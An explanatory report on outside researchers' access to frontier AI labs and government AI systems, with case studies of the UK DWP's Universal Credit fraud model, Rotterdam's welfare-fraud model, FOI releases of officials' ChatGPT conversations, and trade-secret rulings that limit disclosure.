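# Outside Researcher Access to Frontier AI Labs and Government AI Users

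## What is outside researcher access, and what can block it?

Outside researcher access is the ability of people who neither build nor run an AI system to obtain what they need to examine it. Outside researchers include academics, journalists, campaign groups and specialist testing organisations. They usually need something the system's owner holds, such as the AI model, data on how people use it, or the documents behind a decision to put it into service. The owner may be a frontier lab, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the most capable general-purpose models. It may also be a government AI user, meaning a public body that runs an AI system built by its own staff or bought from a vendor. Different laws apply to labs and public bodies, and in many cases no law gives outsiders a right of access.

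### One question about one model

An outside researcher might ask whether a benefits agency's AI wrongly flags some groups of people for fraud. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a fraud model in May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and sends the riskiest requests to a caseworker, who approves or refuses them without seeing the score. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion in total, in the year to March 2025.

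In July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which compares how often the model flags requests from different groups and how often caseworkers uphold those flags by refusing payment. The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers upheld the flags on the older group only 0.58 times as often. It flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and caseworkers upheld the flags on both groups about equally often. DWP judged the concerns about discrimination minimal, kept the model running and said it would retrain it.

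These figures provide much of the answer, but not all of it. A flag is wrong if a caseworker then clears it. If the model flags a share F of a group's requests, and caseworkers uphold a share T of those flags, the rate of wrong flags is F × (1 − T). The older group's rate is therefore 2.80 × (1 − 0.58T) / (1 − T) times the comparison group's, where T is the figure for the comparison group. This ratio is at least 2.80, but its exact value depends on T, which the assessment omits. The ratio is about 2.9 if caseworkers upheld a tenth of the comparison group's flags, and about 4 if they upheld half.

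The label is also doubtful because DWP counts every refusal as a correct flag. If a caseworker wrongly turns down an honest applicant, that counts as a success for the model. The department tested only age out of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others, including race and sex.

To settle the matter, an outsider would want the individual records (score, decision and applicant's characteristics for each request) and a way to run the model on test cases. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sought the training data, model file and code for a welfare fraud model so that it could test the model itself. Its reporters spent two years trying and sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government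 algorithms* (2023) recounts that only the city of Rotterdam gave them the model file, after a year of negotiation. They got the training data only because city officials included it without realising.

### Four things an owner can disclose

**Behaviour** is what a model does, meaning the output it gives for a given input. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can study the behaviour of the released product. This is black-box access, in which a researcher can only send inputs and see outputs. But nobody outside DWP can send its model an invented claim and see the score. Even a chatbot's public version may be a poor guide to the underlying model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits may leave a tester with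 too few results for sound statistics.

**Internals** are the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), its design, its code and the activity inside it as it runs. White-box access is the ability to inspect or alter the parameters and activity. A public body that bought its system may not have the internals to give. At a seminar held by the British charity mySociety, Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch described software from the company Xantura that local councils used to rate the risk of people applying for housing benefit. Xantura's documents listed some of the characteristics behind the rating, but the company withheld the full list even from the councils, claiming it was a trade secret. A council could therefore demand extra evidence from an applicant without knowing why the software had rated that person high-risk.

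**Records of use** show what happened once the system was running: the requests it handled, its scores, the decisions that followed, the complaints and, for a chatbot, the conversations. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and with what results for each protected group. The department gave none of these figures in its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may well be accurate as worded, since the Advances model sends requests to a caseworker who decides on payment, but the rates remain unknown. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims its staff should review.

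**Decision documents and tests** are the papers behind a choice to release or deploy a system. A lab has its safety test results and its reasoning about whether they were good enough. A government user may have a contract, a bias test, and a data protection impact assessment, which British law requires before risky uses of personal data. Sometimes there is nothing to disclose because the test was never run. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A researcher then needs the internals and the records of use to run the missing test.

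Who holds each of these depends on how the system came into service.

| | Lab's public chatbot | Model a public body built | Model a public body bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Open to any user after release; the lab controls it before | Public body | Public body, often through the vendor's software |
| Internals | Lab | Public body | Usually the vendor alone |
| Records of use | Lab | Public body | Public body, sometimes the vendor too |
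| Decision documents and tests | Lab | Public body | Public body has the contract and impact assessment; vendor has the development tests |

### Four routes to disclosure

A freedom-of-information (FOI) law lets anyone request records that public bodies hold. The body may withhold a record only under an exemption listed in the law. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used FOI law to obtain DWP's 11-page analysis of the Advances model from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. For the assessment it published in 2025, DWP also compared claimants by age, nationality, whether they had reported an illness, and whether they were claiming as a couple. It warned that reported illness and claiming as a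 couple cannot stand in for disability and marital status.

Mandated researcher access is a company's legal duty to give qualifying outsiders data or access to a system. The main example is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. ChatGPT has been one of them since August 2026. A university team studying how a social network spreads false claims about an election could apply to a national regulator, which can approve the team and then require the company to supply the data.

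Under voluntary access, the owner chooses whom to let in and on what terms. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's model or review its safety claims, usually by agreement with the lab. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic gave two of them, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, less than a week to test its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Public bodies can also grant access voluntarily. Morgan Currie, who studies automated welfare at the University of Edinburgh, told the mySociety seminar that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania had let researchers use the data underlying its model for predicting child abuse.

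The remaining route is inspection by an official body on the public's behalf. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK since Brexit, looked into the Advances model after hearing that it might discriminate by nationality. DWP agreed to meet IMA staff and showed them classified material during discussions that included a site visit. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) gives the resulting assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, that safeguards are effective, and that the EU citizens concerned face no increased risk of disadvantage.

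Even without using nationality as an input, a model can flag non-UK nationals more often, because other inputs may correlate with nationality. DWP's own ratio of 2.27 shows that this model did flag them more often. The ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so EU citizens may have fared better than the rest, but the IMA published no figure that would show whether they did. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, concluded from DWP's published numbers that the model over-referred older claimants and non-UK nationals, who were then more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims.

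The two routes that give researchers a legal right to access cover different owners. FOI law applies to public bodies and mostly not to companies, while the Digital Services Act applies to very large online services and not to governments. Researchers can therefore make an FOI request about a benefits model that a department built for itself, but they can't use the Act. A lab's chatbot may fall under the Act, but the lab need not answer FOI requests. Neither law covers Xantura, which is not a public body and runs no online service with tens of millions of users. The councils were subject to FOI law, but they could not release a list they had never received.

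### Routine obstruction and justified refusal

Routine obstruction is the habitual use of delay, narrowing, poor data, onerous conditions, legal threats or retaliation against legitimate requests. The definition requires a habit because an owner can have an excellent reason to refuse a particular request. Benefit records contain details of people's health and households. A fraudster who knew exactly which inputs raise a risk score could write a claim to avoid them. An evaluator with access to a lab's safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, would learn ways around them that could do harm if leaked. After five years of trying to extract such information, Hurfurt still accepts the commercial exemption in British FOI law as legitimate and doubts that ruining a company by exposing its trade secrets serves the public interest.

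A justified refusal protects privacy, security or a real trade secret. The lab or agency should identify the harm that releasing that particular record would cause, withhold only the parts that would cause it, and give the same answer whoever asks.

DWP appears to fall short of that standard. In the UK government's public register of algorithms, many fields in the department's entry for the model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, are marked "Withheld under FOI Act - S31", which is the exemption for law enforcement. That exemption makes reasonable sense for the model's architecture. But DWP also used it to withhold the frequency and scale of the model's use, and it is harder to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing those, since the entry itself puts the number of advances at 1.4 million a year.

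Currie and her colleague Alli Spring found stronger evidence in 51 FOI requests to DWP about automation and welfare fraud. In every case but one, the department released its data protection impact assessments only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's FOI regulator. People who asked for the same documents but did not complain did not receive them. A complaint did not reduce any harm the department feared from the parts it eventually released.

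Still, some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with obstruction. Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports told the mySociety seminar that he had wasted a lot of time sending the same template to several countries. A British requester can ask an open question, such as the name of a piece of software, but a Dutch requester must ask for a specific document. A court case does not prove bad faith either, because public bodies have a right of appeal. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* emphasizes that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, but one appeal is not enough to show a pattern.

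### How to measure a scheme

Six measures make it possible to compare arrangements as different as an FOI law and a lab's testing programme. The first is **who may ask**: anyone under FOI law, approved researchers under the Digital Services Act, invited guests under voluntary access, and only officials in an inspection. The second is **what they may see**: which of the four kinds of material, and in how much depth.

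**Time to a decision** matters because systems change while researchers wait. British bodies generally have about a month to answer an FOI request, with possible extensions, while Geiger estimates that six months is common in the Netherlands. He prefers to split a request into three rounds because agencies tend to refuse everything when they receive the whole list at once. He asks first for standard paperwork, then for manuals and performance tests, and finally for code and training data. At six months each, the three rounds could take 18 months.

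The **share of requests that succeed** is less objective than it sounds because it depends on what counts as success. Of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring examined, seven succeeded in full and 24 in part; DWP refused 16 and had no information for four. The success rate is 14% if only full answers count and 61% if partial ones do too. Assessing access therefore also requires judging the **usefulness of what arrives**. DWP redacted some of the impact assessments it released so heavily that little remained beyond the names of the systems.

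The last part of access is **freedom to publish**. Documents released through mySociety's website stay there for anyone to read, and later requesters have built on them. External evaluators may see far more, but Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the standard safeguards for such evaluations. The IMA's staff saw classified data on the Advances model but could give the public nothing more detailed than the assurance.

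## What have freedom-of-information requests revealed about government AI?

FOI requests have given outsiders Rotterdam's complete fraud model, a government department's own bias test of another fraud model, and thousands of pages of officials' conversations with ChatGPT. Only the Rotterdam requesters could run the system and change its inputs. The others got documents showing what officials knew or typed, but no access to the systems themselves.

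### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated, on average, the top 1,000. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

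Rotterdam's first reply to Lighthouse Reports was unusually full. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city sent the source code used to train the model, a list of variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports had enough for a first story, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, on the intimate details used to score people. But reporters could not use the training code to score anyone without the finished model or the data to rebuild it.

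Rotterdam handed over the file for its welfare fraud model in autumn 2022, when it faced possible court action, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city still refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent a web file with charts of each variable. The file's code contained the actual training data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The reporters restricted access to the data and planned to delete it after publication, as the city asked.

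The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each of its 500 trees sorted people using up to nine questions, such as whether they were female, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model was trained on data about people whom the city had already investigated and labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language.

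Braun and colleagues counted anyone with a score in the top 10% as flagged, the same threshold that the city's own code used. They then ran two tests on every input. For gender, the simple test asks whether

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

when the model scores the people in the training data as they really were. The controlled test asks whether

P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

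where C stands for all of a person's other characteristics. To run it, the reporters made two copies of the data, turned everyone in the first into a man and everyone in the second into a woman, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any gap in the scores had to come from the gender input.

In the real data, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's. When the reporters changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics had been offsetting about half of the effect. A table of flag rates would not have shown this. In the controlled test, the model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men. Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents appeared in the flagged group at almost 1.7 times their expected rate, but when the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, this fell to 1.09 times. Most of the disparity came from other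 characteristics that parents tended to share.

Language mattered more. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often in a copy of the data where everyone had poor Dutch as in a copy where everyone spoke it well. Age had the largest effect of any single input, and younger people scored higher. Because the effects added up, the model flagged people more than five times as often in a copy made up entirely of migrant mothers as in one made up of single Dutch men.

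These disparities are large, but they do not prove that the model wrongly accused more people in one group than in another. Neither test accounts for the possibility that groups commit fraud at different rates, and Rotterdam withheld the labels showing who had been caught. The model's training data was also a poor sample of the city's claimants. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random checks. Only 52 were under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's harshest scores were based on very little data. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data to check whether their results depended on this sample, and mostly got similar answers.

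The evidence that the model worked badly is harder to dispute because it came from the city. According to internal documents, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". A 50% improvement is somewhat better than that, but it was still a weak basis for sending investigators into people's homes.

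Rotterdam had put the model on hold in 2021, before the disclosure. According to the WIRED story on the website of its funder, the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city did so after government-backed auditors warned of biased outputs and found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Rotterdam told the reporters that its own assessments had also found bias it could not remove, although it had never run the bias test in its code. The city accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. A public website, *Rotterdam Risk Score*, is based on the released model and shows how it calculates a score.

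### DWP's fairness analysis

In July 2022 Britain's National Audit Office confirmed that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was using machine learning to detect fraud in Universal Credit advances. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* noted at the time that the department had refused to give details despite many FOI requests. Morgan Currie told the mySociety seminar that in 2023 the Information Commissioner warned DWP that it risked contempt of court for not releasing more.

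The Public Law Project eventually obtained the February 2024 analysis that had found disparities between groups of claimants. Unlike the Rotterdam reporters, the charity received a finished test that DWP's staff had designed and interpreted. The department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" in the results, Computer Weekly reported, but the charity saw discrimination. The analysis could not settle the disagreement, because a higher flag rate is unfair only if the extra flags are unjustified or the checks themselves do harm. But it showed that DWP knew of the disparities while keeping them from the public.

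The disclosure had its main effect through Parliament. The Public Accounts Committee, made up of MPs who scrutinise government spending, drew on the charity's evidence when it concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department responded by committing to publish its analysis of bias. The assessment it published in July 2025 therefore resulted partly from a document that the charity had to obtain by request. DWP now releases some figures without a request, but it still uses the model.

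Big Brother Watch later obtained fairness analyses of the Advances model and several pilot tools, Computer Weekly reported in 2025. The analyses showed disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. Those of the pilots are more useful, because a tool in development is easier to change than the Advances model, which already handles around a million requests a year.

None of these papers showed whether the model was worth its costs. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a later letter in which DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that it flagged and staff then rejected. That is at most £1.6 million a year, or about 0.2% of the £0.8 billion DWP pays out annually in advances. The department said its wider controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud, but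 it did not disclose what the model cost to build and run.

### A minister's ChatGPT conversations

On 14 January 2025, *New Scientist* asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, in the form that OpenAI lets users export. Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job.

DSIT refused the request four weeks later. Its *Response* (2025) explained that the export mixed personal and official conversations, and that FOI law covered only the official ones. It estimated that converting the export's technical data file and sorting its contents would take more than 24 hours of work, the limit beyond which a central department may refuse on cost. It also suggested a request that would succeed, for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle had made in his capacity as secretary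 of state. The magazine sent that request the same day, and DSIT released the text on 11 March, eight weeks after the original request.

The release contained seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion meant, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. His one policy question was why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support.

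The release tells the public little about how AI affects government. The text has no dates, so nobody can compare the answer about small businesses with what the minister said or did afterwards. DSIT also decided which conversations counted as official, and outsiders can't check how it sorted them. The release mattered more as a precedent, because it showed that a minister's exchanges with a chatbot could be public records even on a personal account.

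After the *New Scientist* release, DSIT received at least six related requests between 14 March and 1 April 2025 but disclosed no new conversations in response. One requester wanted a copy of the release, and another wanted the chats of every minister in the department or, failing that, just Kyle's. DSIT referred both to material it had already published. It held no records matching a request limited to chats that ministers had conducted through government email accounts. It refused a request for its employees' conversations and, because of the cost, another for the records of all UK ministers.

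The sixth request is the most revealing because it closely followed the wording that had worked. It named four other DSIT ministers and asked for the prompts they had written in their official capacity and the answers they had received, though it covered other AI systems as well as ChatGPT. DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused the request as vexatious, a category that can include good-faith requests if they are burdensome enough. The refusal fits the request poorly because it describes a mass of material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, which the requester had not sought, and recommends naming specific ministers, which the requester had done.

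Other public bodies had nothing to release. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) said that the National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, did not use the chatbots in question. The Scottish Government reported in *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* that it held no records of such conversations for its special advisers in the first half of 2025.

In May 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advised that FOI law covers both what staff generate with AI for work and the prompts they use. If the tool keeps past conversations, the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* requires the public body to search them. The guidance also tells bodies to move official material from these tools into their own records systems, which matters because a request can't recover conversations that weren't kept.

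### Chat logs from Washington state

American reporters got far more material from a much broader request. The public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs, and their reporter, Nate Sanford, received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its records in instalments, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

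City staff mostly used ChatGPT for mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and summarising meeting notes. Sanford reports in Online News Association's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that they also used it to draft policy documents, responses to audit recommendations and replies sent to residents, including those who had emailed about real concerns.

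Cascade PBS's *Bellingham city employee's AI use sparks investigation* reported that the city opened an independent investigation over a chat log in which an employee asked ChatGPT to help "exclude" a vendor from a city contract. The final contract or tender document would probably not have revealed this, because officials rarely state such an aim in documents meant for others to read. Chat logs record an earlier stage of a decision, when people explain to the software what they are trying to achieve.

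Seattle released two years of logs gradually, whereas DSIT treated volume as a reason to release nothing. The contrast suggests that a large request can still succeed. Requesters elsewhere are seeking similar records about senior officials. The FOI disclosure log of the Australian Department of Health includes a request for all records of its secretary's AI use between February and April 2026.

The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that a model's answer depends on the prompt, the training data and the programming, so the public is entitled to know all three. The premise is right, but a city that subscribes to ChatGPT holds only the prompts and answers, while OpenAI holds the training data and programming.

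### FOI requests as a survey method

Researchers can also send the same questions to many public bodies and compare the answers. In *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) asked 44 British bodies in government, healthcare and higher education how they redact documents (black out sensitive passages before release) and whether they use AI to do it. Only one was actively using AI tools, and half replied that they held no formal redaction policy.

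An FOI survey has an advantage over a questionnaire because British bodies have a legal duty to reply. However, the organisation under study still writes the reply, so Chen goes too far in crediting the method with avoiding self-reported data. The law covers only recorded information, so a reply of "information not held" means that a body has no written policy, though its staff may still follow a consistent practice. The replies also would not reveal a worker quietly pasting a document into a chatbot. Chen selected the 44 bodies to span three sectors, so the results do not give a reliable national rate of AI use.

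Currie and Spring studied DWP using requests that other people had already made. They found 51 exchanges on WhatDoTheyKnow, mySociety's public archive of requests, and combined them with official papers and news reports. This let them identify five of the department's machine learning models and some of the data behind them. They call this the mosaic method. It costs little and exposes inconsistent treatment of requesters, but the archive covers only what earlier requesters happened to ask.

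Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch studied Xantura's software for assessing housing benefit claims by asking a few dozen councils for documents about it. The councils sent slightly different documents, which together gave a fairly detailed but incomplete account of how the software worked. This method can work because a vendor with many public customers can keep a passage secret only if all of them redact it.

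### What the successes have in common

Every major successful request followed some public sign that the system existed. Auditors had criticised Rotterdam's model, the National Audit Office had confirmed that DWP's existed, and Kyle had told an interviewer that he used ChatGPT. Currie found that DWP's annual reports, which mention automation but explain little about it, prompted most of the 51 requests to the department. To get a lead of his own before filing a request, Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports asks the press office what AI software the agency uses, what it is called, what data it takes in and whether a private vendor is involved.

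The requesters also sought records that already existed: the finished fairness analysis, the Rotterdam model file, and the conversations ChatGPT had stored. *New Scientist* benefited from specifying a type of record and the capacity in which someone had created it. The Washington request was precise in the same way, even though it covered every subject that staff had raised over two years.

Persistence and the city's attitude both clearly made a difference in Rotterdam. The city released the model file a year after the first documents, when it faced the prospect of a court case. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city had chosen to give "maximum insight" into the model to be transparent and to learn from others. Both explanations may be true, and the legal pressure perhaps made openness the easier choice. Officials also helped in the Kyle case by telling the magazine how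 to word its request.

Successful cases alone can't show which of these factors matters most, since many failed requests were surely precise and persistent too. DSIT's replies to two similarly worded requests, received about a month apart, provide a better comparison. The department released one minister's conversations but refused to release those of four others. The second request was larger, but the different outcomes still suggest that good drafting can't secure a release when officials have enough discretion to refuse.

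### What documents leave out

Government records are written for other purposes, so they may not answer an outside researcher's questions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, obtained government contracts for Fraudcaster, a commercial tool that scores benefit claims for fraud. The Markup reported that the contracts required validation tests, but agencies stonewalled or called the results proprietary when the group asked for them, so it did not learn how well the tool performed.

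A freedom-of-information request can reveal an entire system if the system is simple enough to be a document itself. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and script that rated benefit claimants for fraud. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* reports that Lighthouse Reports obtained it and rebuilt the calculations. To do the same with a modern machine learning model, researchers would need its trained model file and realistic input data.

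Even with both, the Rotterdam reporters lacked the outcome data needed to calculate error rates for each group. DWP has published some comparisons of outcomes but has not released its model. As a result, requesters could not fully test either system for fairness.

Timing also limits the value of disclosure. Under FOI law, Rotterdam released a model that people could run, but the city had stopped using it more than a year earlier, so it no longer affected anyone's benefits. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. Amsterdam later chose to open a model to reporters.

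## Why are so many requests for government AI records refused or delayed?

Agencies refuse many requests for AI records under legal exemptions that protect privacy, policing or a vendor's business. Many other requests fail because nobody created the record, the vendor kept it, or an overstretched office did not look for it. A requester can appeal a weak legal claim, but an appeal cannot produce records that don't exist, such as the results of a bias test the agency never ran.

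### Early tests of American agencies

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests in 23 states to find out how much the public could learn about prediction software in state and local government. The requests covered six programs, including tools for assessing defendants before trial, predicting where crime would occur and screening reports of child abuse. Many governments replied that they had no relevant records. Others said their contracts prevented them from releasing some or all of the information, according to MuckRock's *How to FOIA secret algorithms and White House summits*. Only Allegheny County supplied both the rules behind its child-abuse model and an account of how its designers had developed them.

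Goodman thought governments had failed to stand up for their citizens when they bought the software. "You can really see who held the pen in the contracting process," she said. Vendors and agencies also made excessive claims of trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman thought it was a bigger obstacle that governments often had no documents on what they wanted the software to achieve or whether it had achieved it.

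In *Opening the government's black boxes* (2018), Katherine Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, reviewed the statutes, regulations, advisory opinions and court rulings on disclosing algorithms and examined how US agencies had responded to requests for them. Both the policies and the responses were inconsistent, so requesters had little basis for predicting what an agency would release.

Requests for other kinds of government records face the same problem. In 2020 New York repealed section 50-a, a law that had kept police disciplinary records secret, and many requests for those records followed. Selin and Butcher (2024) note in *How Free Is Information?* that police departments responded differently even though the same FOI law applied to all of them. The wording of the law can't explain those differences.

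Both algorithm studies predate ChatGPT, and neither used a random sample of government software, so they are better evidence of why agencies refuse than of how often they do so. The law has also become somewhat clearer since then. *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes* (Gutiérrez David, 2023) drew on disputes over education software in France, Italy and the UK and found a growing consensus that source code is a public record unless an exemption applies.

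### Current success rates

The US federal government received a record 1,707,197 freedom of information requests in the year to September 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Its backlog of overdue requests grew by 27% to 339,671. Britain's central government bodies received 20,592 requests in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). This was 10% fewer than a year earlier, because requests to the National Archives fell sharply.

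| | US federal government, year to September 2025 | UK central government, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,707,197 | 20,592 |
| Released in full | 9.5% | 26% |
| Released in part | 38% | About 14% |
| No record held | 30% | 19% |
| Refused over cost or fees | 0.5% | 11% |

The US percentages are shares of the requests that agencies closed, while the UK percentages are shares of all requests that government bodies received, including some still unanswered. The usual UK figure for full release, 37%, is higher because it excludes requests that officials could not resolve, most of which sought information they did not hold.

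The choice of denominator matters even more in the US. The Justice Department reports that 94% of requests led to at least a partial release, but this counts only requests for which officials weighed records against the exemptions. They closed almost half of all requests before that stage, for example because they found no records or considered the request improper. They granted 47% of all closed requests in full or in part. The share granted in full was 9.5%, down from the 12.1% that Massoglia (2026) gives for the previous year in *People are requesting more government records than ever*.

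Neither government publishes separate figures for requests about AI. The US total is a particularly poor guide to AI requests because 60% of all requests go to the Department of Homeland Security, many of them from people seeking their own immigration files. Requests for a model's code or test results probably fail for a different mix of reasons.

### Exemptions and administrative failures

Seven causes account for most of the trouble, and only some of them are exemptions.

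| Cause | US federal law | UK law | Exemption or failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record exists | Agencies need not create records | Same | Not an exemption; a failure if the agency should have made or kept the record |
| Vendor holds it | Usually outside the law unless the agency controls the record | Covered only if the vendor holds it on the public body's behalf | A limit on the law's reach; often a failure of contracting |
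| Trade secrets | Exemption 4 | Section 43 | Exemption |
| Law enforcement and security | Exemptions 1 and 7 | Sections 24 and 31 | Exemption |
| Privacy | Exemptions 6 and 7(C) | Section 40 | Exemption |
| Cost | Agencies may charge fees and refuse unreasonably burdensome searches | Section 12 | A lawful refusal; often the result of poor record-keeping |
| Missed deadline | Breach of the law | Breach of the law | Failure |

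An agency that truthfully replies "no record" may still have done something wrong, as Rotterdam did by never running its bias test. The same reply can also mean that staff deleted the record, searched the wrong system or read the request too narrowly, and the requester usually can't tell which. Gabriel Geiger asks for standard paperwork first, which helps because a contract or impact assessment may name the other records.

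The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* points out that open-records laws do not directly apply to vendors. If an agency sends each case to a vendor's model over the internet and gets back a score, the agency never has the model's parameters. It can then refuse a request for them without claiming an exemption, unless its contract gave it a right to obtain them.

### Trade secrets and the Argus Leader ruling

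Anyone who requests records about a purchased AI system will probably run into a company's trade secrets. Vendors often claim that even the most basic details of how their services work are trade secrets, according to MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help*. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information, made up only 0.68% of the exemptions that US agencies cited in 2025, while the two privacy exemptions made up 61%. But those figures cover all kinds of federal requests, including requests for immigration files, which rarely involve company secrets.

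The US Supreme Court made such claims easier to defend in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The department withheld the figures under Exemption 4. Since 1974, federal courts had generally required proof that releasing such information would cause a company substantial competitive harm, and the newspaper won in the lower courts under that test.

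The Supreme Court abandoned the test and ruled against the newspaper. It held that commercial information is "confidential" at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would have kept some requirement of genuine harm.

Suppose a federal agency buys a fraud-detection model and keeps the parameters on its own server. If the vendor shows them to nobody else and the contract promises confidentiality, the parameters meet the Argus Leader definition, even if no competitor could use them. The vendor has largely created the grounds for secrecy through its own practices and a contract clause.

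The ruling has limits that a requester can use. Exemption 4 covers information the government obtained from outside, so it should not cover an agency's own count of how many people the model wrongly flagged, unless the count would reveal something the vendor supplied. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since a 2016 amendment, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, agencies generally must foresee harm to a protected interest before withholding anything. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York read the amendment as requiring foreseeable harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. This restores part of the old test, although the company in that case still kept its information secret.

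Argus Leader also interprets only the federal statute. A city's model falls under state law, and state courts can define trade secrets more narrowly.

### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spain's Supreme Court took a very different approach to BOSCO, a government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, found that the program was denying the discount to people who were entitled to it. It asked for the source code in 2018, but the ministry refused. In February 2019 Spain's FOI authority upheld part of Civio's complaint but rejected the part about the code because of intellectual property, as the Supreme Court's *ATS 14188/2024* (2024) recounts. Civio did get some of the ministry's technical documents, including an analysis of the program's functions and a set of use cases, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

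Those documents described how BOSCO was supposed to work. To find out why it rejected eligible people, Civio wanted to see how the programmers had implemented the rules. Lower courts turned Civio down twice before the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code in September 2025.

Spanish law allows limits on access to protect interests such as intellectual property and public security, but under the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), an agency must justify each restriction and weigh the harm from disclosure against the public's interest in the record. If only part of the record is sensitive, the agency should release the rest. Civio (2025) highlights the court's finding that neither national security nor intellectual property is an absolute limit on a constitutional right to public information.

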